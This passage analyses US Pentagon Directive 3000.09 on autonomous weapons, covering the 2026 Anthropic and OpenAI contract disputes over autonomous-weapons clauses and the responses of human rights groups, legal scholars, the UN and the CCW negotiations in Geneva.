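Horowitz was explaining the 2023 revision and had not led the 2012 drafting, but his account agrees with the original wording and with Paul Scharre's description of a policy with green and yellow lights but no red one. It also counts against the idea that the 2023 reissue lifted a ban, since the 2012 directive had not imposed one.

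These corrections reached specialists, but the mistake persisted. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still telling members of Congress that, "contrary to a number of news reports", American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

### The Pentagon's statement of June 2026

Three months later the Pentagon made one of the mistakes itself. President Trump had just ordered a revision of the directive, and some Democrats in Congress worried that it would reduce human control. In a written reply to NOTUS, an unnamed defense official said the department's position in Directive 3000.09 is that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

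The 2012 text contains no such statement. The claim also does not fit the 2023 reissue, which was in force when the claim was made and exempts certain supervised weapons that select and attack targets themselves. If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, the claim is historically wrong too, because Phalanx has an automatic mode in which nobody approves the individual shots.

The official may have meant something looser. In the same reply, the official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". A commander who decides to turn on an automatic gun has made an operational decision and is responsible for it. If that counts as being in the loop, the official's claim is defensible, but worried members of Congress would learn very little from it, because almost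 any weapon would meet that standard.

Senior officials had blurred this difference before. Carter, who signed the directive, said as secretary of defense that there would always be "a human being in charge of the decision about the use of force", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited*. That was a promise about how the department would behave, which his successors could drop without amending any rule, but a listener could easily take it for a description of the rules.

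In 2013 campaigners overstated the directive's limits and a Pentagon spokesman corrected them. By 2026 the department's position had changed, and it made a reassuring overstatement of its own. This was more misleading than the campaigners' version because people reasonably expect the Pentagon to know its own policy.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

In early 2026, what the directive requires became part of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands.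 Anthropic said in a statement that the latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which is why Anthropic's weapons exception mattered. Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon could put Claude in a lethal autonomous weapon if the weapon passed its legal review and the senior officials approved it. If the directive had banned such weapons, the exception would have prohibited only what Pentagon policy already prohibited. The Pentagon might still have objected on principle to a supplier setting limits, or wanted to keep the option of changing its policy.

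In his statement, reposted as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei said that these weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that the most advanced AI at the time was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The directive addresses the same worry by requiring realistic tests and leaving the decision to officials. On this point, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide whether a weapon is reliable than about whether it must be.

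Amodei's definition also differed slightly from the directive's. He described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and attack of targets. The directive's definition of autonomous weapons is wider because it includes those that a human supervises. Read literally, Anthropic's exception would therefore have allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in some weapons that count as autonomous under the directive.

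The Pentagon and Anthropic did not agree, and the department took what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department and published part of the text. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

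How much this clause prohibits depends on whether any law or policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgment instead. In the 2012 text, the phrase "human control" appears only in the glossary, as part of the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon without that control is an autonomous one, which the senior officials may approve. The Congressional Research Service also reads the current standard as not requiring manual human control of the weapon. Unless another rule requires human control, the clause might not stop OpenAI's models from directing an autonomous weapon that has passed the review.

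OpenAI says this cannot happen because, in addition to the clause, it supplies its models only from the cloud, keeps its own safety software running and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is sensible for a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, but less convincing for one with a working link, which could receive its targets from a computer in a data center. The directive's definition depends on whether a human selects the target, not on where the computer is. OpenAI's other safeguards might well prevent such a use, but they are the company's own and don't come from the directive.

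The contract also cites the directive, in its version of 25 January 2023, as requiring that any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems undergo rigorous testing before deployment. This is a fair account of one part of the policy, though the quoted passage doesn't mention the senior review. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits on its models. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) addressed that claim two days after OpenAI announced the deal.

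In the contract's published wording, only the sentence on testing includes a date. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" in general, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that this means whatever the policy is at the time. The difference began to matter in practice in June, when Trump ordered the directive's revision. Even if OpenAI is right that the contract fixes the 2023 policy in place, that policy lets officials approve autonomous weapons.

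The official's message to NOTUS that month supports OpenAI's argument better than the directive does. If department policy required a human operator in the loop whenever the military used autonomous capabilities, the clause would bar OpenAI's models from independently directing any autonomous weapon. But anyone enforcing the contract would probably start with the directive's text, which contains no such requirement.

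## How did human rights groups and other critics respond?

Campaigners who wanted to ban autonomous weapons disagreed about the 2012 directive. Human Rights Watch welcomed it as a first step, while leading members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control read it as permission to go ahead with such weapons. Several American legal scholars thought a ban was the wrong goal and preferred the directive's approach of reviewing weapons one at a time.

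### *Losing Humanity*

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons two days before Ashton Carter signed the directive. It defined these as weapons that select and attack targets without human input, including those with too little human supervision to matter, such as a weapon with a stop button that nobody has time to press. The report acknowledged that such weapons did not exist yet, but some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years.

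Its examples of precursors included the SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea was testing on its border with the North. The gun could detect people two miles away by day and needed a human command to fire, although an engineering journal reported that it had an automatic mode. The report was also skeptical about human supervision and quoted the writer Peter Singer, who said that operators of the US Army's land-based version of the Phalanx gun had half a second to override it and seldom challenged the machine's judgment.

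Human Rights Watch argued that robots could not follow the rules of distinction and proportionality. A soldier has to understand a person's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from an attacker, and the group thought a robot could not do that. It added that the weapons would probably violate the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that applies the "dictates of public conscience" to cases that treaties do not cover.

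Better software could weaken the argument about distinction, but critics also raised objections that would remain even if the technology improved greatly. They argued that soldiers sometimes feel compassion or refuse to fire on their own people, whereas a dictator's robots would do neither. Leaders might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own troops. If a robot killed unlawfully, it would be hard or unfair to punish the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer, and pointless to punish the robot.

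The report called for a treaty and national laws to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It also called for states to review the relevant technology from the start of development. The directive's two-stage legal review partly met this last request.

### The April 2013 review

In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published their assessment of the directive. They mistakenly claimed that it was in effect a moratorium. They praised it for recognizing that these weapons could fail in ways that harmed civilians, for emphasizing human judgment, and for prohibiting exempt, supervised defenses from selecting people as targets. They hoped other countries would take note, but they also had a series of objections.

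Human Rights Watch correctly pointed out that the directive's waiver for urgent military need doesn't define "urgent." It also warned that the waiver could let a weapon go ahead without certain tests and design safeguards. This warning went too far, because a waiver would leave the ordinary testing and design rules in force. But the worry was reasonable, since no senior official would have to check that anyone had followed those rules. No waiver is publicly known.

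The group also doubted that tests could show how a weapon would behave against an enemy who adapts. It said that proving in advance that a weapon would protect civilians in all circumstances would be very difficult, if not impossible. Simple statistics show why this is true. If a weapon makes no wrong attack in 300 realistic trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, but only in conditions like those of the trials. If the enemy then starts using a new decoy or parking tanks beside clinics, the trials become much weaker evidence.

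The 2012 directive requires testing and training that "ensure" a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, not proof that it works in all circumstances. Even this is more than tests can ensure. The 2023 reissue requires only "sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch criticized the new phrase as weaker, but it more accurately describes what testing can achieve.

The 2013 review argued that the directive made it possible for these weapons to spread, because paragraph 4.e allows foreign sales and a buyer could copy a weapon or lose it to someone worse. But the directive did not create this possibility, since paragraph 4.e just refers sales to existing export procedures. A fairer criticism is that it added no checks to those procedures, even for weapons risky enough to need three senior signatures before American troops used them. The reissue kept this arrangement.

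Human Rights Watch also feared that the Pentagon might let the policy expire after ten years, or drop it sooner if it had invested in the technology or if China or Russia were developing it faster. The policy lasted through its first decade, and the 2023 reissue kept the senior review. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive revised, which is closer to what the group feared.

The last major objection was that the directive did not apply to the CIA, which had carried out controversial drone strikes. Carter could not have fixed this, because as deputy secretary of defense he had no authority over the CIA. The review accepted that a Pentagon directive covers only the Pentagon, and called for a broader government policy. A decade later, Human Rights Watch found that there was still no such policy for the CIA, police or border forces.

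### Critics who saw a go-ahead

The directive first struck Mark Gubrud, on 27 November 2012, as "a stony rejection" of the call for a ban. On closer reading, he found it more complicated and gave it some credit for treating human targets with more caution. But he worried mainly about an arms race, and expected the strongest pressure for one to come from machines fighting machines. He called a policy that was stricter about human targets "a thin blanket" against that danger.

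Gubrud also noticed that the directive protected the Pentagon well from the legal arguments in *Losing Humanity* by making commanders and operators responsible for obeying the law of war. If a critic objects that a robot cannot judge proportionality, the Pentagon can answer that a person makes that judgment. Gubrud thought that this approach "seems calculated" to preempt the report, but his own later research makes it unlikely that the directive was written in reply. In a September 2013 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, republished by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, he wrote that the Pentagon had convened the drafting group in the spring of 2011, about 18 months before the report came out.

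In the article, which was harsher than his first post, Gubrud called the directive "a highly aggressive policy". He argued that its requirements were not much stricter than those for any other weapon, which is close to what Michael Horowitz later said in the policy's defense. He also argued that no amount of analysis or testing could find every software bug, and he expected the military to blame unintended atrocities on technical failures. He thought the directive signaled to arms manufacturers that the Pentagon was serious about autonomous weapons. Some of the department's own leaders, however, treated the senior review as a barrier.

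Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who chaired ICRAC, responded in the *Guardian* on 3 December 2012 with a column titled "America's mindless killer robots must be stopped". In a short note on ICRAC's website, *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines*, he later introduced the column by saying that the directive "gave clearance for the development of autonomous weapons".

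Human Rights Watch's review cited Sharkey's column when it warned that limiting autonomous weapons to attacking equipment would not make them safe, because fights between robots are inherently unpredictable and could harm civilians. Sharkey also observed that most of the failures listed in the directive's glossary are outside the developers' control. An engineer can correct faulty code but cannot stop an enemy from inventing a new decoy. The directive's time limit on engagements is little help when a decoy fools the weapon quickly.

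Sharkey gave a more balanced summary in an April 2013 column for CNN, *Ban the killer robots before it's too late* (Sharkey, 2013). He wrote that the directive gave "a green light" to research and development while presenting "a cautious route" to deployment. This is nearly right, but the caution began earlier, at formal development.

### Why allies read it differently

Human Rights Watch and Gubrud both wanted a ban, but they gave different meanings to the same provisions.

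| Provision in the 2012 text | As a first step | As a go-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval for uses outside the list | An exception to a general prohibition | A way to cross the line with three signatures |
| Conditions for approval | An admission that the weapons are dangerous | Guidelines for weapons that the Pentagon might well approve |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Recognition that human judgment is essential | Perhaps only a decision to send a robot on a mission |
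| Easier rules for semi-autonomous weapons | Not the review's concern | A green light for weapons that could easily become autonomous |

Human Rights Watch saw the directive as the first policy any government had announced on autonomous weapons, and considered some limits better than none. Gubrud instead compared it with the years before 2012, when many people in the military had resisted the whole idea of such weapons.

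Critics disagreed about whether the directive reflected military resistance to autonomous weapons or overruled it. Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch, in a reply that the law professors Anderson and Waxman (2012) posted on Lawfare, wrote that the directive reflected "the discomfort that military leaders feel" about delegating war to machines. Gubrud cited a May 2013 poll in which Americans opposed autonomous weapons by two to one, with especially strong opposition among people close to the military. But he believed that the directive had overruled such resistance. In The New Atlantis (2015), he described it as a decision made "for the military" rather than by it. The text fits either account, because its requirement for three signatures can express reluctance or provide a way around it.

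### The launch of the campaign

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, launched in London on 23 April 2013. Human Rights Watch had co-founded the coalition the year before and coordinated its work. The campaign's founding statement, quoted in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, called for "urgent action to preemptively ban lethal robot weapons" that could select and attack targets without human intervention.

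Treating the directive as a first step gave the campaign a precedent, since other governments could hardly dismiss the subject as science fiction if even the Pentagon saw a need for limits. *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a memorandum that Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch wrote for diplomats in Geneva, described American policy as "generally prohibiting their use" for five to ten years, despite loopholes. This argument overstated the policy and made a treaty seem less urgent, because it suggested that the United States had already restricted these weapons.

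Gubrud's reading of the directive made a ban seem urgent. At the campaign's launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) warned that a ban had to come before investment, technological momentum and "new military doctrine" made the weapons impossible to stop. That sounds closer to Gubrud's reading than to the group's own review from the week before. But telling other countries that the United States was racing ahead could also encourage them to race. The campaign never had to choose between the two readings, and the Stop Killer Robots website has both Gubrud's "full speed ahead" article and a page that calls the directive a moratorium.

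### The case for regulation

The scholars who defended regulation also wanted to protect civilians but thought a ban was a poor way to do so. Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia, a former Pentagon official, criticized *Losing Humanity* on 26 November 2012, the day before Lawfare posted the directive. In *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*, Anderson and Waxman (2012) wanted the United States to develop internal standards, apply them from the design stage onward and encourage other states to adopt similar ones. The directive, which they didn't mention, took much the same approach.

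In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2013 essay for the Hoover Institution, Anderson and Waxman argued that autonomy would arrive too gradually for a treaty to define where a ban should begin. Their example is a small armed robot that scouts for infantry in a town. At first it points out enemy weapons and a soldier decides whether to fire. A later model fires unless the soldier vetoes the shot. A still later one fires by itself and asks permission only if it expects civilian harm above a set level.

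The directive weakens this argument because it draws a line. Under its definition, the robot becomes autonomous with the second model, which selects targets without waiting for the soldier. Malinowski similarly argued that the US military surely understood the difference between a human decision and a machine's. But the dispute over the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile shows how hard the line can be to apply, and negotiators from dozens of countries would have had more trouble than one department.

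Anderson and Waxman had other objections to a ban:

- Civilian and military machines use much of the same technology, so a ban on developing the weapons would be hard to define. Malinowski answered that this was also true of blinding lasers, which states had managed to ban.
- Autonomous weapons might eventually make fewer targeting errors than people do, and a ban would give up that benefit.
- Keeping soldiers at risk so that politicians hesitate to go to war would treat soldiers' and civilians' lives as hostages. The same reasoning would also condemn existing long-range weapons.
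- The states that worried them most would probably ignore a treaty.

The last objection is serious, but it also applies to Anderson and Waxman's own proposal. Malinowski doubted that Russian and Chinese generals would want to exchange ideas with the United States on how to program robots to obey the law. Anderson and Waxman replied that the Chemical Weapons Convention had not stopped Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, from acquiring chemical weapons. Syria was an awkward example because it had not joined the convention at the time.

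In an April 2013 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson compared *Losing Humanity* with the directive and called their approaches "strongly incompatible, indeed opposite". He said the directive expanded legal review to reach back to the beginning of research. He overstated its reach, since the requirement started only at formal development, but he was right that the directive built on existing procedures.

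Anderson mainly objected that Human Rights Watch claimed to know what machines would never be able to do, and he asked whether it meant within fifty years, a hundred or two hundred. He also found it odd for a human rights group to praise soldiers' emotions, when its own reports often described what soldiers had done out of fear or vengeance. He suggested it would be more defensible to argue from precaution that states should ban the weapons now because the likely harm was so great, even without certainty about the technology.

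AI has improved so much since then that Anderson's caution about prediction looks wiser than the report's confidence, though this doesn't show that software can judge proportionality in combat. Some opponents of the weapons made arguments that didn't depend on predictions. The philosopher Peter Asaro held that a human must take part in a decision to kill, however accurate the machine. Greater accuracy would not settle his disagreement with Anderson, who thought what mattered was whether the attacker, human or not, could comply with the law of war.

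Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who taught international law at the US Naval War College, made the most detailed legal case against a ban. Schmitt had written in February 2013 that he usually agreed with Human Rights Watch on key issues but disagreed this time. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) argued that the group had confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. For example, Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles were lawful against troops in open desert in 1991 but not when Iraq fired them at cities. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that could not recognize civilians might lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert.

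This is a good answer to the claim that every autonomous weapon must be unlawful, but it puts a heavy burden on commanders, who have to know that the desert really is empty. Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that burden, arguing that an operator who sends such a weapon among civilians commits a war crime, and that a superior who orders the attack, or knows of it and does nothing, is also responsible. Their answer covers reckless commanders but not one who relies on good test results and then sees a software fault kill forty people. In that case there may be nobody who is guilty of a crime. Human Rights Watch was worried about this gap, although accidents with ordinary weapons can leave it too.

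Schmitt and Thurnher also conceded that legal reviews would probably not hold back autonomous weapons as a class, because the reviews examine a weapon and not its use in a particular attack. This helps their opponents, since any general restraint would then have to come from policy, such as the senior review, which the Pentagon can change.

Schmitt and Thurnher cited Pentagon talking points on the directive, in which the department said it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons beyond supervised systems for local defense. But they predicted that jamming, the speed of combat and the cost of human operators would probably lead the United States to stop keeping a person in the loop for lethal attacks. The talking points may explain why Human Rights Watch credited the Pentagon with a "stated intention" that is not in the directive.

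The case for regulation also depended on openness. Anderson and Waxman wrote that common standards would emerge only if states shared some information about their practices, and they urged the United States to resist its impulse toward secrecy. The Pentagon published the directive, but since 2023 it has refused to say whether individual weapons have gone through the senior review, so other countries have little American practice to learn from.

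### Human Rights Watch in 2023

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic later called the 2012 policy "an important, if imperfect, step", but considered the 2023 reissue an inadequate response to the risks. They welcomed a few changes, including the new requirement that a weapon stay within its intended geographic area. They mainly criticized the Pentagon for barely changing its policy in ten years, while dozens of countries had come to support a treaty.

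The group's new assessment implicitly contradicted its old one. The group said that the reissued directive does not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon and that it keeps the "basic structure and substance" of the 2012 text. If both statements are true, the 2012 directive was not a moratorium either, but the group did not draw that conclusion.

Human Rights Watch had also changed its proposal. Instead of a single ban on fully autonomous weapons, it now wanted to prohibit those that lacked meaningful human control or targeted people, and to regulate the rest. This was somewhat closer to the directive, which also treats human targets more strictly, and the group accepted that the exemption for local defense against equipment "may be legitimate". The remaining difference was that the directive lets senior officials approve weapons that target people, while the group wanted no one to be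 able to approve them.

Human Rights Watch also objected to some small changes in wording. The 2012 definition of an unintended engagement covered force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets, while the new one refers to force "against" them. The group feared that this would leave out harm to civilians near an intended target. A Pentagon official said the aim was to broaden the definition, but the group's reading is more natural based on the wording alone.

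The reissue also deleted several uses of the word "control", including a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. That is an odd reason to remove this phrase, which is about hackers and other intruders taking over a weapon. The reissue still lists cyber attacks among the causes of failure.

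The group asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It also wanted Congress and the president to adopt prohibitions and support a treaty. Congress has since met a small part of these requests by requiring the Pentagon to report waivers to the defense committees, though not to the public.

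## How did other governments and the United Nations respond?

In April 2013 a UN investigator praised the 2012 directive as a form of moratorium and asked every state to declare one. Britain refused, and defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that hardly any existed. American diplomats then took the directive's standard of human judgment to the CCW talks in Geneva, and by 2025 the negotiating text contained similar wording. The directive clearly influenced documents that cite it or that American officials wrote, but its influence on the Geneva text, though plausible, is mostly undocumented.

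### The Heyns report

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) doubted that armed robots could always follow the law of war, worried that nobody would be legally responsible for what they did, and thought that machines should not have the power of life and death over people.

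Heyns defined "lethal autonomous robotics" almost exactly as the directive defines autonomous weapon systems, and he cited the directive's glossary as a source, along with Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* and a British military document. But he applied the definition differently from the Pentagon. He wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with "full lethal autonomy", and listed the Phalanx gun and the Israeli Harpy among systems with lesser degrees of it, though both are autonomous weapons under the directive. He counted a supervised weapon only if its supervisor had no real power to override it. Phalanx might have met that test, since its crew may have only seconds to react.

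Heyns commended the directive as "an important process of self-regulation" by a country likely to produce such weapons. He wrote that it imposed "a form of moratorium", but in the same paragraph he described it more accurately as a ban on developing and fielding the weapons "unless certain procedures are followed".

Human Rights Watch made the same mistake that month when it called the directive a moratorium, but neither can have copied it from the other's published text. Heyns's report is dated 9 April, about a week earlier, but became public only at the end of April, according to Stop Killer Robots (2013). They may have discussed the directive privately or misread it separately.

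The moratorium Heyns proposed was much stricter than the directive. He wanted states to stop at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until they had agreed on an international framework. Under the directive, laboratories could still build and test prototypes, and the three approving officials did not have to wait for any other country. Heyns hoped the American example would help win support for national moratoria, but a government that copied the directive would have adopted an approval procedure rather than a moratorium.

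He also asked states to be as open as possible about how they review weapons, including the measures they use to test robotic systems. The directive meets part of this request because it is public and lists what the three officials must check, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to publish any results.

### The Human Rights Council and the British reply

The Human Rights Council discussed the report on 30 May 2013, in its first debate on such weapons, according to UNA-UK's *UN report calls for moratorium on development of Killer Robots*. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch (2013) called on the United States to take the lead against them and repeated its claim that the directive required, for now, a human "in-the-loop".

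Pakistan called for a ban. Britain was the only state to oppose both a ban and a moratorium, according to Mines Action Canada, a campaign group. The other states did not necessarily agree with Heyns, since a delegation could ask for more discussion without committing itself to anything. The United States did not declare a moratorium, although Heyns had already credited it with a form of one.

Britain stated its position on 17 June in a House of Commons debate. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records that Nia Griffith, a Labour member, had sent her speech in advance to Alistair Burt, the Foreign Office minister who replied. She had written that robots "may never" be able to meet the requirements of the law of war. According to UNA-UK's *Parliamentary debate*, Burt called this "absolutely correct" and went further, saying that they "will not". The campaign group Article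 36 reported that he also said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

He still rejected a moratorium, according to Stop Killer Robots' *United Kingdom debating killer robots*. In a later letter he stressed that the government did not want to rule out developing the technology, as Article 36 noted with disappointment in *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots*. The letter is hard to reconcile with the speech, because Britain would lose little by promising not to build such robots if they can never be lawful.

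Burt took a stricter view of the law than the Pentagon, which assumed that some autonomous weapons could be lawful and had lawyers examine each one. But his statement only described what the British government believed and planned, and a later minister could change the plan in another speech. The directive made named officials responsible for checking.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Burt could be categorical partly because the British armed forces reserved the word "autonomous" for machines far more advanced than any they owned. A Ministry of Defence doctrine note of 2011, the British document in Heyns's footnote, described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system would perceive its surroundings and choose from several courses of action the one that would achieve what its commander wanted. A machine that responded to its sensors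 by following fixed rules was "automated", however little help it needed.

Heyns cited the British note beside the American directive as if they agreed, but they classify Phalanx, a gun both navies have used, differently. Under the directive, the gun is autonomous in automatic mode because its computer selects the target. The British definition makes it automated, because the computer only checks an object's speed and course against set criteria and cannot understand what the captain is trying to achieve. The definitions would still disagree if no sailor could stop the gun, since the Pentagon would then call it an unsupervised autonomous weapon and the British would still call it automated.

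The effect of a pledge or treaty against autonomous weapons depends on the definition it uses. Under Britain's definition, a British pledge never to build them would not have ruled out any weapon in service anywhere. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons as the United States defined them would have covered Phalanx, unless it made an exception.

In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence complained that Britain's definition differed from those of most other governments and asked for a new one. The government declined, but by 2025 British diplomats in Geneva were discussing which tasks a machine performs, as the directive does. They argued that "selecting" a target includes identifying it, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute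 SIPRI. That brought Britain closer to the American approach, but most other delegations were also discussing the weapons in these terms, so Britain may not have taken it from the Pentagon.

### The directive in Geneva

On 15 November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in May 2014 to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The meeting's mandate did not define these weapons or mention the directive, and the word "lethal" made it narrower than the directive, which also covers non-lethal weapons such as jammers.

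This difference persisted in 2025, when most states wanted to drop "lethal" because a weapon that wounds people or destroys objects raises many of the same problems. The United States, China, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping the word and pointed out that it was in the group's mandate, as Bruun and colleagues report. The American delegation was therefore defending a narrower scope than the Pentagon applied in its own policy. It did at first support a compromise, a note explaining that a weapon is not excluded from the description just because it can also be used without killing anyone.

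By the end of the experts' first meeting, held from 13 to 16 May 2014, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See had joined Pakistan in calling for a ban, in effect rejecting the directive's main idea that senior officials may approve such weapons case by case. At the second meeting, in April 2015, the American delegation said that the directive neither encouraged nor prohibited the development of lethal autonomous weapons. This was a fair summary, and it contradicted Heyns's talk of a moratorium.

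The directive has shaped American diplomacy ever since. *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law of war center, calls it the foundation of the American approach and says that in practice commanders and operators must remain able to intervene and override a weapon. That is stricter than the 2012 text, which allows some homing missiles that nobody can recall. A foreign diplomat who relied on such a summary would think the two sides in Geneva were closer than they are.

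It is harder to show that other governments borrowed from the directive. In 2023, 14 CCW members, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, proposed a draft treaty built on "meaningful human control", the rival standard. In August 2025, eleven European states, including France and Germany, argued that the human involvement the law requires depends on context. The United States had been saying much the same about human judgment for nearly ten years, so it may have helped to persuade them. But the idea is fairly obvious, and European officers could have reached it on their own.

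### From the guiding principles to the political declaration

In 2016 the CCW's members replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus. One is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another covers "human-machine interaction" and allows its extent to vary with the context.

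The eleven principles do not contain the phrase "human judgment". The principle on responsibility resembles paragraph 4.b of the directive, which covers the duties of the people who use these weapons. But supporters of a ban had also insisted on human responsibility for years, and the principle passed because states that disagreed about nearly everything else could accept it.

The directive's wording does appear in a document the United States wrote alone. On 16 February 2023, three weeks after the directive's reissue took effect, the State Department published a "Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy", the subject of a law journal note, *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The declaration is a list of non-binding commitments that other governments could endorse. Under the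 February version, states would make sure their personnel exercised "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior officials would oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, a looser version of the directive's senior review.

Here the same government used the same unusual phrase within a month, so the link is about as certain as it can be without a drafter's testimony. The revised declaration of November 2023 dropped the phrase and called only for "appropriate care", although it kept the clause on senior officials. More than 50 states eventually endorsed this version, which lacked the directive's central standard. The declaration also seems to have lost momentum. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* suggested that another series of summits could absorb some of the work "previously done" under it.

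### The negotiating text of 2025

From 2024 the expert group worked on a "rolling text", a draft list of elements that a future agreement might contain. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, kept updating it. The table compares the 2012 directive with GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December 2025.

| Subject | 2012 directive | Rolling text of December 2025 |
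|---|---|---|
| Human role | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Lawful use needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Limits | The weapon finishes in the time its users intend, or stops or seeks human input | States limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements |
| Mistakes | Reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" | "Mitigate the risk of unintended engagements" |
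| Interface | Trained operators can readily understand it | "Understandable human-machine interfaces" |
| Testing | Realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts | Testing that includes realistic simulations |
| Later changes | Retest the weapon after a software change | Review changes that significantly affect targeting or the weapon's effects |
| Senior approval | Three officials must approve uses outside the list | No counterpart |

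The strongest sign of borrowing is the term "unintended engagements", which the directive's glossary defines and few people outside the military would use. Interfaces, training and testing are weaker evidence, because anyone who wanted to prevent accidents with a complicated weapon would think of them. In 2022 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea jointly submitted a paper of principles and good practices to the group. The Pentagon's vocabulary could have reached the text that way, but the joint paper doesn't prove that it did.

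The most distinctive part of the directive, the senior review, did not appear in the rolling text and so had no visible effect on the talks. This is unsurprising, since states rarely accept treaty rules on which of their officials must sign what.

The phrase about human judgment looks like a compromise between the American standard and the campaigners' one. According to Bruun and colleagues, the chair introduced it to bridge the two, and most states liked that it included both "judgment" and "control". India and Israel had reservations, partly because they were unsure whether the phrase covered a weapon's design as well as its use. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the law of war already requires human control and judgment, even though no treaty spells this out. The United States replied that control and judgment are useful guidance for obeying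 the law, but not legal requirements in themselves.

The chair's text used the American word "judgment" alongside "control". In June 2025 the American delegation called this phrase a new term and opposed putting the two together "in a single package", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It argued that states did not understand the terms in the same way and that combining them left even more room for disagreement. It said the group should instead explain the existing law in detail and list specific measures for applying it.

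This fits the Pentagon's removal of several uses of "control" from the directive two years earlier. It also suggests that the United States had less influence than the similarity between the two phrases implies. The chair had attached "judgment" to "control", a word American officials had spent years trying to avoid, and had made both requirements for lawful use.

### What the expert group decided in 2026

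The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. When the chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, the Armenian delegate welcomed its continued emphasis on "the crucial role of human judgment", according to a machine-generated transcript from the United Nations (2026). Switzerland had hoped for more. It called the draft the minimum it needed to move forward and warned against weakening it.

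The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). "Selecting" and "engaging" are the directive's two tests. The extra word "identifying" came from states such as India, Japan and Singapore, which feared that the group might otherwise regulate guided missiles.

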